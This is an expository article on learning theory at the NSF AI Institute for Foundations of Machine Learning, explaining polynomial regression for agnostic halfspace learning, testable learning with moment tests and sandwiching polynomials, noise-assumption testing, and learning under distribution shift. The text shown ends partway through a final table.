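# Learning theory at the NSF AI Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning: noise, testable learning and distribution shift

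## What is the institute, and what problems does its learning theory address?

The NSF AI Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML) is a research institute led by the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin), with partners at other universities and at Microsoft Research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) chose UT Austin in 2020 to lead IFML, one of its first seven AI institutes. The programme now has 27 institutes, according to UT Austin. IFML's director is Adam Klivans, a professor of computer science at the university. Davidson (2025), in *UT to Lead the Next Gen of AI*, lists IFML as one of five institutes to win a second round of funding, under a $100 million initiative. IFML's grant is $20 million over five years, according to UT Austin News' *UT Expands Research on AI Accuracy and Reliability*.

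Much of the work the institute advertises is applied, such as faster MRI scans, protein design and image generators. Its learning theory starts from a problem these projects share. In *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML)*, Klivans, Dimakis and colleagues describe neural networks for MRI that perform extremely well in controlled tests but become fragile in clinics with different scanners, imaging protocols and patients. This is an example of distribution shift. In *Learning Beyond the Data*, a UC San Diego interview from April 2026, Klivans called distribution shift a major barrier to relying on models that predict disease across different patient populations, and asked how anyone can trust a model trained in one setting when it is used in another.

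### The learning problem

A learner receives examples (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers, such as measurements on a patient, and y is a label, +1 for ill and −1 for healthy. An unknown distribution generates these pairs, and the distribution of x alone is called its marginal. The learner outputs a classifier, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. We judge the learner against a set of candidate classifiers, called a concept class.

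The standard example of a concept class is the set of halfspaces. A halfspace computes a weighted sum of the measurements, w·x, and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold τ and −1 if it doesn't. It divides the space in two with a flat boundary. If the boundary passes through the origin (τ = 0), the halfspace is called homogeneous.

In the realizable case, some halfspace makes no errors. Linear programming can find one in polynomial time, because each example gives one linear inequality on w and τ. In the agnostic case, the labels may be arbitrary. If opt is the lowest error of any halfspace, the learner must reach error opt + ε, for a small ε that the user chooses. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, suggest imagining an adversary who takes cleanly labeled data and flips the labels of an opt fraction of it. Such noise is far worse than random flips,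 for which efficient algorithms exist, but milder than contamination, where the adversary may also replace the inputs.

Agnostic learning of halfspaces doesn't need much data. Ignoring constants, d/ε² examples are enough to ensure that the halfspace with the fewest mistakes on the sample does nearly as well on fresh examples. Finding that halfspace is harder. With 100 variables and ε = 0.1, the sample has about 10,000 points, and flat boundaries can split that many points (in general position) in more than 10^240 ways. Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, cite hardness results that make an efficient algorithm for arbitrary marginals unlikely, even for halfspaces. The theory therefore covers computing time as well as sample size, and most of its positive results make assumptions about the marginal but none about the labels.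 Typical assumptions are that the inputs are Gaussian, uniform random bits, or log-concave (the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for Gaussians and for uniform distributions on convex bodies).

### Polynomial regression

The method behind most of the results predates the institute by over a decade. Kalai and colleagues gave up the search over boundaries and fitted a polynomial to the labels:

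1. Expand each example into all its monomials up to degree k, that is, all products of at most k coordinates, repeats allowed.
2. Find the polynomial p of degree at most k that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| over the sample. This is a linear program.
3. Choose the cut-off t between −1 and 1 that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, and output the sign of p(x) − t.

Suppose each classifier in the concept class has some degree-k polynomial whose average squared difference from it is at most ε² under the marginal. Then the output has error at most opt + ε, given a number of examples polynomial in d^k/ε.

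The proof starts with a cut-off t drawn at random from the interval between −1 and 1. An example gets the wrong label only if t lands between p(x) and y. Since the interval has length 2, the chance of that is at most |p(x) − y|/2. The best t does at least as well as a random one, so the error on the sample is at most half the average of |p(x) − y|. Since p minimizes the average absolute error, its error is no larger than that of p*, the polynomial that approximates the best classifier c. The average absolute error of p* is at most that of c plus the average gap between c and p*. The absolute error of c is 2 on each example it mislabels, so this sum is at most 2·opt + ε in expectation. The error on the sample is therefore at most opt + ε/2 in expectation, and the other ε/2 covers the difference between the sample and fresh data.

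Absolute error is less sensitive to flipped labels than squared error, which is the usual choice and easier to compute. If p(x) = 10 and an adversary flips the label from +1 to −1, the squared error at that point rises from 81 to 121, while the absolute error rises from 9 to 11. A flipped label never changes the absolute error by more than 2, but its effect on the squared error grows with the size of p(x), so a few flipped labels where p(x) is large can distort the whole fit. With squared error, the same argument gives only a constant multiple of opt (Kalai and colleagues get 8·opt + ε for one version). If the best halfspace errs on 10% of the data, that version's error bound is at least 80%, which is too weak to be useful.

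Kalai and colleagues also note that a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, a standard tool of the time, achieves the same guarantee with small changes. The kernel normally reduces computation by avoiding the need to write out the monomials, but it doesn't help here because the analysis needs about d^k examples anyway.

The d^k factor in the method's computation grows quickly with the degree k. With 100 variables, there are 5,151 monomials of degree up to 2, which a laptop can easily handle. There are about 4.6 million of degree up to 4, and about 4.7×10^13 of degree up to 10. At eight bytes per number, storing a single example expanded to degree 10 would take about 375 terabytes.

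The polynomial's degree is therefore the key quantity. Kalai and colleagues proved that degree of order 1/ε⁴ is enough for halfspaces when the inputs are uniform bits or uniform on a sphere. For Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas, Kane and Nelson reduced this to 1/ε² in 2010, which is the best possible. Pesenti and colleagues, who work outside IFML, have now nearly matched that with an argument that covers many other classes. They first blur the classifier, replacing its label at x with the average label at random points near x. Blurring changes the classifier mainly near its boundary, so the size of the boundary, weighted by the Gaussian density, limits the resulting error. A low-degree polynomial can then closely approximate the blurred function. The table gives the resulting degrees for Gaussian inputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in 1/ε.

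| Concept class | Degree that suffices | Degree known to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Signs of degree-r polynomials | r²/ε² | r²/ε² |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | log m/ε² | about √(log m)/ε |
| Convex sets in d dimensions | √d/ε² | none listed |

Even a degree of 1/ε² is large. For ε = 0.1 it suggests a degree near 100, which with 100 variables means around 10^59 monomials. "Polynomial time for every fixed ε" describes how the running time grows with the number of variables, d, and doesn't imply that a hospital could run the algorithm in practice.

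Diakonikolas, Kane, Pittas and Zarifis (2021) proved that, for Gaussian inputs, no statistical query algorithm, meaning one that uses only approximate averages of the data, can learn halfspaces to error opt + ε in fewer than roughly d^(1/ε²) steps. This class includes gradient descent and most other known techniques, but not every possible algorithm. The bound also applies only to error opt + ε. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, cites a 2015 result by Daniely that reaches 1.01·opt + ε, or any other constant factor above 1, in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. This tradeoff between accuracy and speed recurs below.

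All these guarantees assume a particular marginal, and nothing in the regression checks it; testable learning adds the check.

### Moments and sandwiching polynomials

Any such check needs a property of the data that a computer can measure, and moments are one such property. A moment is the average of a monomial, such as x₁·x₂, and its degree is the number of factors. For a standard Gaussian, the average of x₁·x₂ is 0, the average of x₁² is 1 and the average of x₁⁴ is 3. If two distributions have the same moments up to degree k, every polynomial of degree k has the same average under both, because a polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials.

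A classifier isn't a polynomial, so we can't infer its behavior directly from matching moments. Sandwiching polynomials let us do this indirectly by bounding the classifier above and below. For example, the graph of a halfspace in one variable is a step from −1 to +1. One smooth curve can stay on or above the step while another stays on or below it. The curves must be apart near the jump, and they move off in opposite directions far from the center, but the average gap between them is small if little of the data lies in those places. If both curves are polynomials of degree at most k and their average gap is at most ε, they are L1 sandwiching polynomials. The L2 version requires the average squared gap to be at most ε.

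Chebyshev's inequality gives a worked example for the halfspace that answers +1 when x ≥ 10 and −1 otherwise. The constant −1 never exceeds this halfspace, and the quadratic 2(x/10)² − 1 never falls below it. The gap between these two bounds is 2x²/100, which averages 0.02 under any distribution where x² averages 1. At most 1% of the data can therefore get the label +1 under any such distribution. The squared gap depends on x⁴ and averages 0.0012 for a standard Gaussian.

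Quadratics are enough in this example because the boundary lies far out in the tail. If the boundary were at zero, they would be useless, because a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 can have 99.9% of its mass just to the right of zero, while a Gaussian has only half its mass anywhere to the right. For halfspaces in general under Gaussian inputs, the sandwiching degree is again around 1/ε².

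Ordinary regression only needs a polynomial that is close to the classifier on average under the training marginal, so the polynomial may be far from the classifier where that marginal has no data. The sandwich inequalities hold at every point, which makes them useful when the inputs may come from a different distribution.

### The classical bound for distribution shift

Under distribution shift the learner has labeled examples from a training distribution and only unlabeled inputs from a test distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter trained on the mail of current users and then handed to a new user, who has marked nothing yet. Leaving aside sampling error, they show that every classifier h in the class satisfies

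test error of h ≤ training error of h + λ + discrepancy.

The joint error λ is the smallest sum of training error and test error that a single classifier in the class achieves, and f* is the classifier that achieves it. The discrepancy between the two marginals is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers f₁, f₂ in the class, between the probability that they disagree on a training input and the probability that they disagree on a test input.

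The bound follows from the triangle inequality. The test error of h is at most the test error of f* plus the rate at which h and f* disagree on test inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on training inputs by at most the discrepancy. Their disagreement rate on training inputs is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding these terms gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the training and test errors of f*.

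We can measure the first term on the training data, but we can't measure the second, because λ includes the error on test labels that nobody has. Suppose the new user counts newsletters as spam and the old users didn't. The new user's unlabeled mail looks the same as it would if they liked newsletters, but no single filter suits both this user and the old ones, so λ is large.

Some dependence on λ is unavoidable. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proves this with an extreme example. Suppose a classifier f labels the training data, and the test inputs have exactly the same marginal distribution. In the first case f also labels the test data, and in the second every test label is reversed. The learner sees identical data in both cases, so if it does well in the first, it is wrong almost everywhere in the second. In the second case λ equals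 1, because any classifier is wrong on each point in either training or testing, so its two error rates sum to 1. The example is therefore consistent with the classical bound but rules out a guarantee of error λ/2. Letting the learner refuse to answer doesn't help, because it would also have to refuse in the first case, where f labels the test data correctly.

The paper calls this construction contrived, and I think hospitals rarely reverse all their diagnoses. But the problem also arises in milder settings. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines the common assumption that any given input has the same label probabilities in training and in testing. Even under this assumption, no method without test labels is guaranteed to succeed unless the training and test input distributions are also similar and some classifier in the class does well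 on both tasks. Reweighting the training data to resemble the test inputs doesn't solve this, because it can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another that looks the same to the learner.

The bound is also somewhat loose. Stavropoulos observes that when there is no shift, the discrepancy is 0 and λ is 2·opt, so the bound is 3·opt even for a classifier whose error is opt.

That leaves the discrepancy, which depends on the inputs alone. It improves on cruder distances such as total variation, which compares the probabilities of all possible events. Total variation can be at its maximum even when the test inputs differ from the training inputs only in the last decimal place, and no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, who introduced the discrepancy in *Domain Adaptation* (2009), similarly object that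 such distances can be large even when adaptation should be easy. The discrepancy compares probabilities only for events that matter to the class, and for halfspaces a moderate number of unlabeled examples is enough to estimate it well.

The discrepancy is hard to compute from those examples. Two halfspaces disagree on a pair of opposite wedges, so computing it means finding the pair, over every possible position and angle, whose share of the data changes most between training and test. Ben-David and colleagues turn this type of calculation into a learning problem, in which one trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. But that is agnostic learning with an arbitrary marginal, the problem that looked hopeless above, so they use a heuristic in their experiments. If a heuristic misses the best classifier, it underestimates the distance, and a safety guarantee can't rely on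 an underestimate.

All known algorithms for computing the exact discrepancy take exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees, according to Klivans and colleagues. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first hardness result for computing the discrepancy in general. Klivans (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning with Distribution Shift*, called the difficulty of computing such distances "the main stumbling block for efficient algorithm design". The institute's researchers get around this difficulty by requiring less of the learner. In TDS learning, the learner chooses one classifier, tests the new inputs against that classifier only, and may reject the whole test set. In PQ learning, it may abstain on individual points.

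## Can a learning algorithm check the assumptions it relies on?

The error bound for polynomial regression holds when the inputs are, say, Gaussian. If they aren't, the classifier may be poor, and the user can't tell from its output. No finite number of examples is enough to test whether the inputs are Gaussian. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) gives a short proof. For a test that uses m examples, draw many more than m² points from a Gaussian, and define a new distribution that picks one of these points at random each time. A sample of m examples from the new distribution will almost certainly contain no repeats, and without repeats it can't be distinguished from a Gaussian sample. But the new distribution is not Gaussian, because it only produces points from a finite list, and a Gaussian would produce any of those points with probability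 zero. It is possible to test whether inputs are uniform random bits, but this takes about 2^(d/2) examples for d bits, or about 10^15 for 100 bits.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, get around this by testing only what the learner needs. In their model, now known as testable learning, the algorithm receives labeled examples from an unknown distribution. It either rejects them or accepts and outputs a classifier, and it must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

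- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, its classifier has error at most opt + ε, whatever the distribution of inputs and labels.
- Completeness: if the marginal really is the assumed one, such as a Gaussian, the algorithm accepts.

An algorithm could trivially meet either condition alone, by always rejecting or always accepting. Together, the conditions allow it to accept data that are far from Gaussian, as long as the learner still succeeds on them. *Testing Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Vasilyan, 2025) describes a variant in which the algorithm never rejects but falls back on a slow method that needs no assumption, so a false assumption makes it slower but not less accurate.

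The guarantee is relative to opt, the error rate of the best halfspace. If opt is 39%, a classifier that errs on 40% of the data can pass. A rejection shows only that the assumption failed, and the classifier may still be good.

### Why a validation set is not enough

In the realizable case, opt is 0, so the target is an error of at most ε, and the algorithm can use held-out labeled examples to check whether its output meets that target. If the output doesn't, the assumption about the inputs must have failed.

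In the agnostic case, fresh examples still give an accurate estimate of the classifier's error, but opt is unknown, so there is nothing to compare the estimate with. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan describe a learner that runs with ε = 0.01 and produces a classifier with 25% error. Perhaps the inputs aren't Gaussian, and the learner missed a classifier with almost no errors. Or perhaps the inputs are Gaussian, and every classifier in the class errs at least 24% of the time. The algorithm must reject in the first case and accept in the second, but the validation error is 25% in both.

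### The moment test

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's test for Gaussian inputs ignores the labels and works as follows:

1. Check that very few examples have an extremely large coordinate, and discard those that do. Otherwise a handful of extreme values could dominate the averages.
2. Compute the average of every monomial of degree up to k over the remaining examples.
3. Compare each average with its known Gaussian value, such as 15 for x₁⁶.
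4. Reject if any average is off by more than about d^(−k). Otherwise accept, and output the result of polynomial regression.

The tolerance is so tight that the test can reject data that are almost exactly Gaussian, a defect that later, tolerant tests repair.

Completeness is easy to prove because, with enough examples, the sample moments of Gaussian data are close to their true values. Soundness is harder because a polynomial can approximate a halfspace well only if little of the data lies near the boundary or far from the center. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that if data has nearly Gaussian moments, little of it lies in either region, whatever the direction of the boundary. Their argument requires moments up to degree about 1/ε⁴ and applies only to halfspaces.

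Gollakota and colleagues lowered the degree to about 1/ε² and covered many more classes by using L1 sandwiching polynomials. Regression works only if the average of |p − f| is small on the actual data, where p is the approximating polynomial and f is the best classifier in the class. An ordinary approximating polynomial doesn't guarantee this, because |p − f| isn't a polynomial and so the moments don't determine its average.

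But if p₁ and p₂ are the lower and upper sandwiching polynomials for f, the gap between f and p₁ is at most p₂ − p₁ at every point. This difference is a polynomial of degree k, so if the data pass the test, its average over the data is close to its average under a Gaussian, which is at most ε. The lower polynomial is therefore close to f on the actual data, and the usual proof for regression applies.

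The polynomials' coefficients can't be too large, because if the test lets each moment be off by δ, the average of a polynomial can be off by δ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Gollakota and colleagues use linear programming duality to show that suitable sandwiching polynomials exist for f exactly when f has nearly the same average under every distribution that passes the test. They could therefore prove the second statement without constructing any polynomials.

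The resulting algorithm handles any function of a constant number of halfspaces in about d^(1/ε²) steps. It works for Gaussians and other strongly log-concave distributions (those whose density is a log-concave function times a Gaussian), provided it is given the moments of the assumed distribution. For a single halfspace under a Gaussian, the running time matches both ordinary regression and the statistical query lower bound, so checking the assumption adds almost no running time.

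### When checking costs more than learning

For convex sets, learning takes far more examples when the algorithm must also check its assumptions. With Gaussian inputs, an ordinary agnostic learner can get within 0.1 of opt using about 2^√d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester-learner needs 2^(cd) examples for some constant c > 0. So no general method can turn every agnostic learner into a tester-learner without greatly increasing the number of examples.

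Gollakota and colleagues traced the difference to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit noise. To define it, we label m random inputs with fair coin flips and find the classifier in the class that best matches the labels. Its score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by m. The Rademacher complexity at size m is the average of this best score (strictly, of its absolute value). It equals 1 if the class can fit any labels and is close to 0 if the class can't fit noise.

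If the complexity at size m is at most ε/5, about m + 1/ε² examples are enough for testable learning, though a fast algorithm may need more. If the complexity is at least 5ε at some large size M, any tester-learner needs on the order of √M examples.

The proof of the lower bound reuses the finite list of points. It draws M Gaussian points, labels them with coin flips, and uses a data distribution that samples from them. A learner with far fewer than √M examples sees no repeats, so its data look like Gaussian inputs with random labels, and by completeness it must accept. It has no information about the labels of the other points, so it errs on about half of them. But some classifier in the class partly fits the M labels, so opt is at most 1/2 − 2ε and soundness fails.

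For halfspaces, the complexity falls in proportion to √(d/m), so about d/ε² examples are enough, as in ordinary agnostic learning. For convex sets, it stays at about 1 even when the number of points is exponential in d. This is because, in high dimensions, almost certainly none of the random Gaussian points lies in the convex hull of the others, so a convex set can include any selection of them and exclude the rest. The ordinary learner avoids this problem only because its guarantee assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, and for convex sets nobody can check that assumption efficiently enough to benefit from the faster algorithm.

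### Polynomial time at the price of accuracy

The moment test computes an average for every monomial that the regression uses, so it is as impractical as the regression when ε is small. Much faster learners exist for homogeneous halfspaces if the error can be a constant multiple of opt plus ε, written O(opt) + ε. Vasilyan illustrates the idea with an even simpler algorithm that adds up y·x over the sample and uses the sum as the weight vector w. With clean labels and Gaussian inputs, the sum points in nearly the right direction. Flipping a small fraction of the labels can't turn it far, because small subsets of a Gaussian sample have small sums. The error is proportional to opt up to a logarithmic factor. Every step of this argument uses the Gaussian assumption, and so do the analyses of the algorithms that remove the logarithmic factor.

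Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces*, turned one of these better algorithms into a tester-learner that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The algorithm first runs gradient descent on a smoothed version of the error count to get a candidate w, then has to check that w is close in angle to the best halfspace. For Gaussian inputs, this closeness follows from the amount of data in certain small rectangles near the boundary of w. Diakonikolas, Kane and co-authors, who work outside IFML, reached a similar result in the same year.

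A moment test of constant degree can estimate the share of data in such a rectangle only to within a constant, such as 0.1, which is useless if the rectangle should hold 0.5% of the data. But each rectangle lies in a thin band around the boundary of w. Since the algorithm knows w, it can count the points in the band directly and run the moment test on those points alone. If the band holds 1% of the data and the rectangle should hold half of the band's points, an error of up to 0.1 within the band means the rectangle holds between 0.4% and 0.6% of all the data.

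Two homogeneous halfspaces at a small angle can still disagree on most of the data, because an arbitrary distribution could put most of its data in the pair of thin wedges where they differ. The last tests divide space into strips parallel to the boundary of w and check low-degree moments in each strip. They certify that the two halfspaces disagree on a share of the data at most proportional to their angle, as they would under a Gaussian.

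The output is a halfspace, which is easier to interpret and use than the sign of a high-degree polynomial. But the theorem doesn't specify the constant in O(opt). If it were 5, the error bound would be about 5% for a data set with opt = 1%, but 50% for one with opt = 10%, which is no better than guessing.

These tests also compare the data with one particular distribution. If x₁ is uniform on an interval, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of x₁⁴ is 1.8, whereas for a Gaussian it is 3. A test tuned to the Gaussian would therefore reject data that are uniform on a cube, although halfspaces are just as easy to learn there. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) introduced universal tester-learners, which must accept every distribution in a family.

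Their test checks only that the data in the band aren't squeezed together in any direction v perpendicular to w, without comparing the data with a target. The Paley–Zygmund inequality guarantees that Z = (v·x)² exceeds half its average with probability at least ¼·(average of Z)²/(average of Z²). For a Gaussian this ratio of averages is 1/3, so the probability is at least 1/12. It is therefore enough to show that the average of Z² is at most a constant times the squared average of Z, a form of hypercontractivity, for every such v at once. A sum-of-squares program, a type of convex optimization, searches for an algebraic proof of this bound.

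The search succeeds for distributions that satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function of the inputs can vary if its slope is small. These include all strongly log-concave distributions and the uniform distribution on a cube, and they include all log-concave distributions if the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture about convex bodies holds. The error is still O(opt) + ε, and the result applies only to homogeneous halfspaces.

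### Testing assumptions about the noise

If the labels can be arbitrary, a fast algorithm can only guarantee an error within a multiple of opt. Assumptions about the noise can remove this limit. Under Massart noise, a halfspace determines the correct label of x, and the label flips with a probability that may depend on x but never exceeds a fixed bound below 1/2. For example, doctors might mislabel 40% of ambiguous scans and 1% of clear ones. The 2023 tester-learners reach error opt + ε in polynomial time under Massart noise, but they assume the noise is Massart without checking.

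In *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) also check the noise assumption. Completeness now requires the algorithm to accept if the inputs are Gaussian and the labels follow a homogeneous halfspace with Massart noise. Soundness requires error opt + ε for any labels. Their algorithm achieves both in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, as long as the noise bound stays a constant distance below 1/2.

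The algorithm takes a candidate halfspace v from any learner designed for Massart noise. Another halfspace v′ can have lower error than v only if more than half of the labels contradict v in the region where the two disagree. Checking each v′ separately would take exponential time, so the algorithm uses moments in strips to certify two facts about every v′ at once. The first is that the share of data on which v and v′ disagree is within about 1% of its Gaussian value, plus or minus ε. The second is that the examples that contradict v are not concentrated in that region.

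The second check needs a different kind of test. Massart noise can flip many labels in one place and none in another, so the contradicting examples look like a Gaussian sample with points selectively removed. A test that compares moments would reject them. Goel and colleagues check only that the averages of squared polynomials aren't too large, a condition that removing points can't violate. They suggest running this algorithm first and using the slower moment test only if the algorithm rejects.

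The bound below 1/2 is essential. If every label is a fair coin flip, ordinary learning is trivial because every classifier errs half the time. But a tester-learner must certify that no halfspace does better, and Goel and colleagues show that this is as hard as agnostic learning. The known hard cases for agnostic learning have labels that no fast statistical query algorithm can distinguish from random ones, although some halfspace predicts them better than chance. A fast tester-learner would have to accept truly random labels. On a hard case it would either reject or find a classifier that beats chance, and either way it would distinguish the hard case from randomness. A second proof rests on the hardness of learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography.

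In February 2026, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and UC San Diego removed the restriction to boundaries through the origin in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*. General halfspaces are harder because one side may have a small probability γ. Sandwiching polynomials are then useless unless the average gap between them is below γ, and a fixed gap that small takes degree about 1/γ². Diakonikolas and colleagues construct polynomials whose gap is a small fraction of γ, with a degree that grows roughly as the sixth power of the boundary's distance from the origin. For γ = 0.001, the distance is about 3.1 and, leaving out constants, the degree falls from a million to about 4,700. They conjecture that a degree growing as the square of the distance would be enough.

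The table compares running times for Gaussian inputs and error opt + ε, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

| Labels | Halfspaces | Ordinary learning | Testable learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massart noise, bounded below 1/2 | Homogeneous | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Massart noise, bounded below 1/2 | General | d^(log(1/ε)) | d to a power of log(1/ε) |
| Fair coin flips | Homogeneous | Trivial | d^(1/ε²) |
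| Arbitrary | Homogeneous | d^(1/ε²) | d^(1/ε²) |

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues is polynomial in d, but the exponent grows as 1/β², where β is 1 minus twice the noise bound. If up to 40% of labels can flip, β is 0.2 and the exponent is on the order of 25. They also prove that statistical query algorithms can't avoid this dependence, even when the boundary passes almost through the origin.

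### Testable property testing

In November 2026, Xi Chen, Renato Ferreira Pinto, Nathaniel Harms and Rocco Servedio, of Columbia University and the University of British Columbia, extended the idea to property testing. A property tester decides whether an unknown function has some property, such as being a halfspace, or is far from every function that has it. It usually queries the function's value at chosen points, and users can run it to check whether a type of model fits before training one. Most fast property testers assume a particular input distribution.

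*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) lets the tester abstain, but only if the distribution isn't the assumed one. Any other answer must be correct under every distribution. For conjunctions (ANDs of variables or their negations), this guarantee requires almost no extra queries. About 1/ε are enough, whereas a tester that makes no assumption and never abstains needs about d^(1/3). Monotone functions, whose value never falls when an input rises, are much harder. About √d queries suffice if the inputs are uniform bits, but a nonadaptive tester that can detect when this assumption fails needs at least 2^(d^(1/4)), up to constants in the exponent.

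Halfspaces fall in between. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) gives a tester that needs about d^(2/3) queries, where d is the number of variables, compared with about d for a tester without assumptions. With a million variables, that is roughly 10,000 queries instead of a million, ignoring constants. If the tester sees only random examples, √d of them are enough under an exact standard Gaussian. But at least d^(2/3) are needed if the variance may differ even slightly between directions, so the √d guarantee depends on a detail that few users would think to question.

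### Competing only with stable classifiers

Another response to doubtful assumptions is to weaken the benchmark. *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) compares the learner only with classifiers that still do well after a small random perturbation of each input. Suppose a halfspace makes no errors, but 30% of the data lie extremely close to its boundary. Perturbation pushes about half of those points across, so the benchmark counts this halfspace's error as about 15%. Perturbation barely changes the error of a halfspace with a wide margin between its boundary and the data.

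The perturbation smooths the classifier, as in the proof by Pesenti and colleagues, so low-degree polynomials can approximate it even where many data points lie near the boundary. The inputs then only need to be concentrated (for example, bounded), not Gaussian. The result covers classifiers that have well-behaved boundaries and depend on a few directions in the input space, which the learner doesn't know in advance. A halfspace depends on one direction, and an intersection of m halfspaces depends on at most m. The analysis also improves earlier results for learning intersections of halfspaces with a margin.

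A tester-learner keeps the original benchmark, or a multiple of it, but may reject the data and leave the user without a classifier. A smoothed learner returns a classifier for any concentrated data, and concentration is fairly easy to check because it is enough that the moments don't grow too fast. But its guarantee is weak when the only good classifiers have boundaries that run through dense data.

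## Can a learner certify its accuracy on new data that have no labels?

A tester-learner needs labels from the distribution where people will use its classifier. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may have thousands of its own scans but no confirmed diagnoses to compare with the model's output. In 2023, Klivans and colleagues defined testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) for this situation. The learner receives labeled examples from a training distribution whose marginal is of a known kind, such as a Gaussian. It also receives unlabeled inputs from a test distribution, about which it assumes nothing. It either rejects the test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier, and it must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

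- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has error at most ε on the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the training and test marginals are equal, the learner accepts.

This is the realizable version, in which a single classifier f in the concept class labels both the training and the test data without error. For arbitrary labels, the permitted error also grows with the joint error λ. Completeness applies only when the training and test marginals match, so a learner may reject a harmless shift, and the hospital cannot judge the classifier's accuracy from a rejection.

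Without shift, held-out examples are enough to certify accuracy in the realizable case, but under shift they measure only the error on the training distribution. The usual way to make a learner more reliable is to run it several times and keep the classifier that does best on fresh labeled examples. Under shift, even this step needs a new argument because the test data have no labels.

Testing whether the two marginals are equal doesn't help either. As in testable learning, the test would need an impractical number of examples, and it would also reject shifts that don't affect the classifier.

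### Comparing moments

The most general of the 2023 algorithms has three steps:

1. Average every monomial of degree up to 2k over the test inputs, and reject if any average is far from its value under the training marginal.
2. Find the polynomial p of degree k with the smallest average squared error on the training data.
3. Output the sign of p.

The proof uses a transfer lemma. If p₁ and p₂ are polynomials of degree k, then (p₁ − p₂)² is a polynomial of degree 2k. Its average on the test inputs is therefore close to its average under the training marginal, as long as the moments match and the coefficients aren't too large. For example, if p₁ = x₁ + 0.1·x₂² and p₂ = x₁, the squared difference is 0.01·x₂⁴. This averages 0.03 under a standard Gaussian, and also on any test set where x₂⁴ averages 3.

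The true classifier f isn't a polynomial, but it lies between its sandwiching polynomials, p_down and p_up. At every point, therefore,

(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)².

Both terms on the right are squared differences of polynomials, so their averages transfer from the training inputs to the test inputs. Suppose the average of (p_up − p_down)² is at most γ under the training marginal. Since p fits the training labels at least as well as p_down does, the average of (p − p_down)² is at most 4γ. The average of (p − f)² on the test inputs is then at most about 10γ. The sign of p is wrong only where p and f differ by at least 1, so the test error is also at most about 10γ.

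This argument needs L2 sandwiching. In testable learning, the regression uses labels from the same data that pass the moment test, so the proof only needs some good polynomial to exist. Here the regression uses only training labels, so the proof must show that whichever polynomial it finds also works on the new data. The absolute difference between two polynomials isn't generally a polynomial, so matching moments doesn't control its average.

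For arbitrary labels, the theorem allows error 32λ + ε. If λ is 2%, the bound is 64%, which is worse than guessing.

### Finding the points with uncertain labels

For halfspaces in the realizable case, Klivans and colleagues found a much faster method that uses the disagreement region, an idea from active learning. The learner finds the classifiers that are still plausible after training, then counts the test points on which they disagree.

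Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the boundary is a line through the origin, whose angle training determines to within 0.01 radian either way. The plausible lines sweep out two opposite wedges, each 0.02 radian wide. Any point outside the wedges is on the same side of every plausible line, so its label is certain. A standard Gaussian is spread evenly over all angles, so the wedges contain 0.04/2π, or about 0.64%, of its points.

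If the target error is 2%, the algorithm rejects when more than 1.5% of the test points lie in the wedges, leaving 0.5% for sampling error. It accepts a test set with 1% of its points there, even if the rest form a tight cluster that looks nothing like a Gaussian, and rejects one with 3% there, even if the learned line is exactly right.

With more variables, the learner must locate the boundary more precisely, to within about ε^(3/2)/(10√d) radians for d variables and a target of ε. For 100 variables and a 2% target, that is about 0.00003 radians. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the learner needs about 350,000 labeled training examples and 7,500 unlabeled test inputs, which an ordinary computer can handle.

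The method fails for general halfspaces. With 100 variables, a boundary at distance 10 from the origin cuts off less than 10^(−22) of a Gaussian. All the training labels will then be the same, so they don't reveal the boundary's direction. Any point farther than 10 from the origin could be on either side, and nearly half of all Gaussian points are that far out.

The algorithm for general halfspaces therefore handles two cases. If both labels appear often enough in training, it recovers the boundary and counts uncertain points as before. If one label is extremely rare, it predicts the other label everywhere and checks the moments of the test data up to degree about log(1/ε), which certifies that few test points lie far out in any direction. The table omits constants and smaller factors in the exponents.

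| Concept class | Training marginal | Labels | Cost of TDS learning |
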